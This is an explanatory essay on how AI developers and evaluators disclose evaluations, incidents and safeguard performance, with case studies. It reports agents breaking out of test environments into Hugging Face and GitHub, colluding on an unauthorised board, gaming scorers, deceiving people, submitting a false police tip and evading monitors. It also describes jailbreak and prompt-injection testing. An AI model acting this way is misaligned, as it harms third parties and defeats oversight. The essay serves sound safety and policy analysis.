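*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

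The researchers could publish the design because they had removed most of the hazard before the trial began. The virus they used does not cause disease, and the tasks used unrelated biological materials, so completing them all did not produce anything dangerous. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for the trial and had a representative on the board, although under its own tiers the detailed methods of such studies would normally stay private or within trusted networks. Choosing harmless stand-ins when planning a test makes it possible for a developer to publish much more about it.

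The paper is also a good model for reporting uncertainty. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started, and published their analysis plan and code. They disclosed that they had lowered the standard for one task after the trial but before they knew which group each participant had been in. They also reported that their data were consistent with the AI group being anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely to succeed as the internet group.

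That range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so "no significant difference" does not mean that AI gave no help. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A developer that quoted only the two percentages to show that its current model is safe would be misleading people, particularly since the models in the trial are now well out of date.

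The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated company network for practising attacks. The institute had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

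These figures are very useful to defenders and contain no instructions for an attack. The costs are too low to stop many attackers. The older model's failures show that the range was hard and that the ability is new. Even the perfect score has a margin of error, since 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The institute also accounted for the missing run, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes to an unrelated infrastructure problem.

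The AI Security Institute disclosed facts that weaken its result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and said so in the two-sentence abstract of its full paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where a hurried reader will see it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two more such facts: no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

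In September, another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. To reconcile the two results, a reader would have to compare the defences, the model version, the time allowed and the elicitation methods. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, outsiders cannot resolve a disagreement like this.

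### One test in three versions

In an invented example, a developer tests whether its new model can help people find out why virology experiments have failed. Five sentences are the same for every audience:

> We tested a near-final version of the model with its safeguards off. It answered 79 of 120 questions correctly (66%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 74%). Twelve virologists averaged 55% on the same questions. Before the test, we decided that a score above the virologists' average would trigger our stricter safeguards. The model crossed that threshold, so we have applied those safeguards.

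Other sentences change with the reader. The letters stand for names that the agency's version would print in full.

| Subject | Public | Vetted experts | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | "We are concerned about a small group with little laboratory experience trying to make a dangerous virus." | Adds: "The questions cover three stages of the work at which we expect such a group to fail." | Adds: "The virus is X, and the stages are P, Q and R." |
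| Questions | "We include one example, about a harmless virus used in teaching." | "We include ten examples, without the names of viruses or materials." | "We attach all 120 questions and the model's answers." |
| Elicitation | "Three specialists spent three weeks on elicitation, using web search and extra training. The score rose from 51% to 66%." | Adds: "Search added 6 points and training on published troubleshooting guides added 9." | Same as for the experts |
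| Results by stage | "We left out the scores by topic because they would show where the model helps most. They do not affect our conclusion." | "The model answered 40 of 50, 25 of 40 and 14 of 30 questions correctly in the three stages." | Adds: "These are stages P, Q and R, in that order. Four answers contained advice that our reviewers could not find in published work." |

The sentence on elicitation matters to every reader because, if the specialists had stopped at 51%, the developer could have reported that its model did worse than the virologists.

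The agency gets the questions and the names because it may have to act on them. It gets no more detail about the extra training than the experts do, because that detail is a capability secret and would not help the agency decide what to do about virus X.

If the experts' version labeled each of the ten examples with its stage number, an expert could probably identify P, Q and R and then see from the scores where the model is strongest. The developer should therefore shuffle the examples and leave out the stage numbers. The developer could also strengthen the public version with a sentence from the agency confirming that it has read the full report and that the missing details support the conclusion.

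### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually publish an evaluation report when they release a model, but their staff may have been using it, or a stronger one, for months. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that waiting until release to report hides real risks. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue aims of its own and sabotage the company's research.

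METR approached disclosure differently from the Forum, which later sorted the facts about a given test by audience. METR wanted companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely inside the company. It also wanted them to publish their policies for deciding when to build stronger models, when to disclose dangerous abilities, and how to limit the risks of internal use. It called for better whistleblower protection so that the public would hear if a company broke its own policies. METR's June 2025 *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* covers the information outsiders need to see these risks.

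METR did not ask companies to announce every new ability immediately. It compared new abilities to software flaws, which responsible researchers do not publish on the day they find them, and conceded that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft.

Companies have moved some way in this direction. OpenAI published an announcement about Astra in August 2026, before the model's release, and in September it described an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. METR's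 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

A company without such a review can still report its results in a few sentences. It might write: "Our staff are using a model that outperforms all our public models on hacking tests. It has not reached our highest risk threshold. An outside evaluator has confirmed both statements." Rivals would learn that the company is ahead, but nothing about the model's design, training or compute.

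## Reporting incidents

A developer can plan what to publish about an evaluation, but an incident comes without warning, and the developer may have to alert someone before understanding what happened. The developer may also have to reveal information it had planned to keep secret. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it had to mention an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

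### What a report should contain

A useful incident report covers eight things, and each of them can expose something.

| Field | What readers learn | What it can expose | What is usually safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Whether they should check their own systems | Steps of an attack that still works | The kind of action, the dates and the number of victims |
| The task | Whether anyone had asked for the behaviour | Contents of a dangerous test; an unannounced project | The kind of task, and whether it called for the action |
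| Permissions | Whether they run the same setup | The layout of the developer's network | Whether the model had internet access, and which safeguards were off |
| Harm | How serious the incident was | Victims' names and private data | The type and extent of the harm, and how the developer looked for it |
| Time to detection | How long such behaviour can go unnoticed | How long an attacker would have | The dates, once the developer has closed the gap |
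| Cause | Whether it could happen to them | Training methods; unpatched flaws | The main causes in general terms |
| Fix | Whether the response is adequate | What the monitoring looks for and misses | What the new measure does, but not what triggers it |
| Whether it could recur | Whether to keep using the system | A weakness that is still open | Which models still show the behaviour, and how the developer checked |

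Permissions matter because incidents that sound alike can need different remedies. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during hacking tests and acted against real organisations. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment without open internet access, so OpenAI needed stronger isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet, but that a configuration error had connected it. Preventing that error requires better checks before a test begins. British government testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and had to reconsider what a model should be able to do with it.

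The cause is the hardest field to write because it contains most of the capability secrets. But some of the most useful facts about a cause reveal none of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the misbehaving agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Any developer can act on this by looking for impossible tasks in its own tests and giving models a way to stop.

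A report can describe a fix without including the details an attacker would want. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A model that read this description would not learn which actions trigger the classifier.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

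*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons among developers, researchers and governments, and is usually voluntary. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. *Incident response* is stopping the incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

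If a model breaks into a supplier's systems, the engineers who shut the model down are responding to the incident. The company is reporting the incident when it notifies the state, and sharing information if it later warns its rivals about the weakness.

The Forum argues that confusing the three leads to bad rules. If a law requires companies to report every anomaly, officials may miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. If telling a rival about a near miss creates a legal duty to report it, companies will tell rivals less. And an authority that receives reports may lack staff who can act on them.

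The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. Their point about volume is reasonable, but under a narrow definition the public would hear about incidents below the threshold, including early signs of something worse, only if companies chose to disclose them. The Forum would leave those incidents to voluntary channels, such as its own private channel for members.

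The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the authority expects a full explanation of the cause. Lawmakers can avoid this by asking for very little at first.

### Deadlines

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a developer's first report needs only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a reportable incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can send this report before it knows the cause.

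| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
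| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadline in days. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

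SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers a catastrophe that causes harm. It also covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if these kill or injure someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Companies may redact some of the safety documents that SB 53 makes them publish, but incident reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law.

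These deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that seldom checks its logs can go months without having to report. They also cover only reports to authorities, so they do not require the developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. Other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, may require this, but often the developer decides whether to tell the victim.

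### Disclosure in stages

Computer security has an established way to warn people about a flaw without helping attackers. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days for people to install it. Since 2025, the team has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of telling the maker, without describing the flaw.

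This arrangement protects the people who find flaws, because many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. The deadline also stops a company from keeping them quiet indefinitely.

AI developers can follow the same practice when a model exploits an ordinary software flaw. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI described the type of product and said it had told the maker about the flaw. It named the product a week later.

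The comparison with software security fails for the model's own behaviour. A patch can remove a software flaw, but a developer cannot yet show that training has removed a model's tendency to cheat. Other companies' models may have the same tendency, and a developer that waits for a complete fix could leave others running similar tests without a warning for years. It should therefore withhold the details of the software flaw until there is a patch, but describe the model's behaviour promptly. Incentives also differ, because a security researcher usually wants to publish, while a developer that discovers its own model misbehaving may have nobody pressing it to do so.

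For most incidents, disclosure can go in this order:

1. **Within hours**, the developer stops the activity and tells the people affected. They need times, accounts and technical details so that they can check their own systems.
2. **Within days**, it sends authorities the basic facts, marking what is uncertain.
3. **Soon afterwards**, it publishes a short notice. This can come on the same day if it would not help anyone repeat the attack.
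4. **After the fix**, it publishes the full account and corrects anything it got wrong.

The short public notice might read like this invented one:

> On 3 May we found that one of our models had entered another company's computer system during a test. We stopped the test that day and have told the company. The model did not have permission to use the internet, and we do not yet know why it entered the system. We have searched this test's records for similar cases, but not the records of earlier tests. We will publish an update by 1 June.

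A report's description of its search matters because early counts of incidents are often too low. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. To disclose quickly, the company had used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which models, dates and kinds of test the search covered, and whether these were the only incidents.

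In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its scan had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic was right to publish its notice in July, because waiting for the larger search would have delayed a warning that other developers could use. It had also promised to update the notice if details changed.

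### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the July break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible; the test they were taking; which safeguards were off |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI | The name of the flawed product; misuse of four accounts on other services; plans for an outside investigation |
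| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report, with missed warnings, causes and fixes |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | An independent account of how the agents behaved and why |

OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and went public within a day. Detection was much slower, as the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how much this mattered. OpenAI disclosed the missed warning in August. It also acknowledged that these tests had run without its chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

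METR's outside investigation changed the public account of the incident. People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

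Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in the time, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR warned that these agents made mistakes and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

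OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of their work. It removed details of how the internal model was trained and used, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. The report opens with the same assurance as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, that no unmarked redaction mattered to the conclusions.

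These redactions matter little for understanding what the agents did, but they matter more for judging whether OpenAI's training made the incident likely. OpenAI reported that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model, but the investigators did not check that account. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists other questions outside the investigators' remit, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

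Current law might not have required OpenAI to report any of this to California. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in would probably count under SB 53 only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, but Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Under the EU code, OpenAI had until 25 July to report the break-in if it was a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model that the code covers.

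### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a week after OpenAI's announcement. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, the team had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

AISI's *Incident Report* includes nearly all the information a reader would want. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting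 harm.

Before publishing, AISI reported the incident to GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI did not have to wait for a software patch, because the worst behaviour consisted largely of deceiving people.

AISI also described its own mistakes. It had set up some runs so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models grew more capable, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such admissions help other testers, who may have made the same choices, and are of almost no use to an attacker.

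AISI said in August that the evidence was mixed on whether the agent knew it was acting against real people. On 23 October, AISI (2026) followed up with an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and how alignment failures had contributed. The reasons directly affect whether the behaviour could recur, but AISI did not delay its first report to find them.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Having two accounts helps because the tester knows the test best, the developer knows how it trained the model, and readers can compare them. Anthropic counted nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. AISI's total of ten also includes one run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

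### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious events, in which Claude submitted forms it should not have, worked around access restrictions, or ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

The company did not name the organisations, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It said that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked not to be named. It had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. Both reasons for withholding information are good. An organisation may want to stay anonymous permanently, but the technical details become safer to publish once it has fixed the weakness, so a developer in this position could promise to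 add them later.

One case became public in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to the police.

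The model's false tip did little damage, partly by luck. If investigators had received it and taken it seriously, they could have wasted weeks on it, and a prompt notice from the company would have been the easiest way to stop them. A company can tell the police to ignore a false tip before it understands why its model sent it.

When an incident has a victim, the report should give separate dates for when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told the victim. Readers can then tell whether a delay came from late discovery, which calls for better monitoring, or from the developer being slow to notify the victim afterwards.

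### What aviation does with near-misses

A 1974 plane crash showed the danger of keeping near-misses private. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

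AI companies would find NASA's scheme hard to copy. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so one pilot's report is difficult to trace. There are only a few frontier developers, so a report that "a developer's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models" would identify OpenAI without naming it. California will face this problem when it begins publishing anonymised annual summaries of its incident reports in 2027. Pilots also seldom reveal anything that a rival airline could use, while the logs of an AI incident can contain training methods and working attacks. A pilot normally knows when something has gone wrong, but a developer may have to search millions of transcripts to find out.

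Aviation's approach fits better inside a company, where reports come from engineers who notice something odd and may fear blame for a badly designed test or for delaying a training run. The OpenAI team that saw unauthorised messages in May had noticed a near-miss more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on how to raise concerns and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

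## Reporting how well safeguards work

An incident shows that a safeguard failed once, but outsiders also need to know how often it fails. That takes four measurements: the share of harmful requests the safeguard stops, the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks, the effort needed to defeat it, and the time the developer takes to repair it. A developer can publish all four without helping an attacker if it leaves out working attacks, the exact scores at which its filters block a request, and most weaknesses it has not yet repaired.

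### Harmful and harmless requests

Developers need to report both the share of harmful requests a safeguard misses and the share of harmless requests it blocks, because a safeguard that blocked everything would miss nothing. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter stops 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though both error rates are 1%.

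When a filter blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said these "fallbacks" occurred in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes requests Anthropic was right to block, so it is only an upper limit on wrongful blocks. The figure is also an average, and a biologist may meet far more blocks than a novelist. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. A developer can get the same effect just by loosening a filter, so developers should also report whether the filter still stops as many harmful requests.

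Keeping the rate of wrongful blocks secret would protect very little, because any customer can estimate it. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* estimates it by asking the model harmless academic questions and counting refusals. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so a published rate should include the date it was measured.

To interpret results on harmful requests, readers need to know which safeguards were on and where the requests came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like this can overstate a new model's advantage. The tests used a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker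 it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist the attackers it trained against.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer out of a model, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would make it less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If the model receives 100 harmful requests a day, a 1% rate still allows about one success a day. To show that attackers succeed at most once a year, the testers would need about 110,000 attempts without a success.

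A developer should therefore publish the number of attempts next to any result of zero, and say how narrow the test was. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns in its card that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test covered only two decoys during unusually hard hacking tasks.

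The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others went. But real attackers learn from refusals, and once they find something that works, they can reuse it on other requests and share it, so their success rate can go from zero to nearly 100% in an afternoon. The testers' attempts may not be independent either. A developer learns little more from three hundred small variations on one idea than from a single attempt.

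Repeated attempts help attackers even if they learn nothing from their failures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. A developer could therefore truthfully say that such a safeguard stops 99.4% of attacks, or that it fails in about one scenario in twelve when attackers get 15 attempts. In another test, OpenAI avoids this ambiguity by plotting results against the number of attempts allowed.

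### Effort

Because attackers adapt, a developer should also report how hard its testers tried. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a way to measure this. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a *red team* (people who attack a system to test it) to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer then plots the hours each tester spent against the requests they got answered.

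Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total time. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts.

The developer can then compare those hours with the time attackers are willing to spend. If defeating the safeguards takes 200 hours and the model's help saves only 50, a rational attacker will not bother. But this reasoning fails if one person finds a way past the safeguards and shares it with everyone else. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, including on social media and black markets, so that the developer can act before the risk exceeds its limit.

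The total hours, the number of attempts and the testers' skill level are safe to publish, but a breakdown by topic can be an attention hazard. Readers should also know whether the testers used AI, since automated attackers can make thousands of attempts for each hour of human work.

### Repair

To judge a fix, readers need the date the developer learned of the weakness, the date of the fix, and evidence that it works. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

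The announcement describes what an attacker would have gained from the technique without explaining how it worked. The gain was small, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and all eight of the other models listed could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, and said that a US government testing centre had tried both the old and the new safeguards. This is a good example of how to report a repair, but it has two gaps. Blocking one technique 99% of the time is little evidence of whether variations on it would be blocked, and readers cannot work out how long the repair took because Anthropic did not say when it first heard from Amazon.

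Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It combines how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others can find the technique. A public technique gets the full score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a working attack can therefore raise its severity score. A developer could safely publish how many jailbreaks it had found at each severity level and how quickly it fixed them.

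### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour publishing more about safeguards often appeal to a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is now applied to security in general, and holds that a system should stay secure when attackers know its design. Designs leak sooner or later, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a design. Outside experts can also find mistakes in a published design before attackers do.

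The principle only partly fits safeguards that learn from examples. A classifier has no separate key, because its weights are both its design and its secret. Anyone who obtained the weights could search for mistakes without the developer seeing. Retraining a classifier also takes longer than changing a key, and nobody can calculate how many mistakes it contains the way a cipher's designers can calculate how long it would take to try every key. Keeping a classifier's weights and exact thresholds secret is therefore reasonable.

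Developers can describe some of the parts that people design without helping attackers much. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers should and should not block. They should stop ransomware, for example, but allow debugging. Anthropic has also explained that the classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning that they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. An attacker could learn most of this from a few refused requests, while a security professional learns what to expect. Anthropic says the margin is larger than in earlier launches but does not publish the thresholds that set it.

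Hiding when a safeguard acts can harm honest users. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described this safeguard, but users could not tell when it acted. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Visible blocks give attackers some feedback, but they also let users report the safeguard's mistakes.

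Kerckhoffs's principle is most useful as a rule for testing. A developer should tell its red team how the safeguards work, even if it tells nobody else, so that a good result does not depend on the attackers' ignorance. It should then publish how much the team knew.

Some weaknesses have no foreseeable fix, so a developer cannot wait for one before disclosing them. OpenAI disclosed in Astra's card that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was right to publish this, because anyone who relies on such monitoring needs to know that it is getting weaker, and the card describes the kind of failure without explaining how to cause it.

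### What two developers disclose

OpenAI put much of its evidence on Astra into one system card. Anthropic spread its evidence on Fable 5 across a card, a launch announcement and later posts. SC Media summarised the attack results.

| Measure | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | Refusal rates for biology, violence and hacking prompts, with 95% intervals, for the model without its classifiers | Automated attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time on mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
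| Harmless requests blocked | A chart comparing safe handling of harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, including correct blocks |
| Effort to defeat | Results by number of attempts | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours; no universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific tasks |
| Repair | Retesting against jailbreaks found in earlier testing | Over 99% of attempts blocked with one reported technique |

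OpenAI's figures show more clearly how uncertain each result is and how quickly protection weakens as attackers keep trying. Anthropic's give more detail on what human attackers achieved and which requests the company intends to block. The two sets cannot show which company is better protected, because the tasks and attackers differed and OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that protect it in use.

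Both companies could make it easier to compare their safeguards over time. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Opus 5's, and that it had found no critical jailbreak. These statements would be more useful if they included the three rates and the hours spent searching for jailbreaks.

### Safeguards that competitors would want

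Some safeguards are also capability secrets. A more accurate classifier blocks less legitimate work, so it annoys fewer paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may flag such work. Good safeguards also let a company sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is available to approved organisations. A careless rival that copied the safeguards might release a dangerous model sooner.

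A safeguard can still do much more good if other developers copy it than if one developer uses it alone. In an invented example, five developers each receive 100 harmful requests a day, and 20% succeed, for a total of 100 successes. One developer finds a method that cuts its own rate to 5%. If it keeps the method to itself, the total falls to 85. If its attackers then all move to the other four developers, the total returns to 100. If all five use the method, the total falls to 25. The Amazon case shows that moving can be easy for attackers, since so many other models could write the same exploit code.

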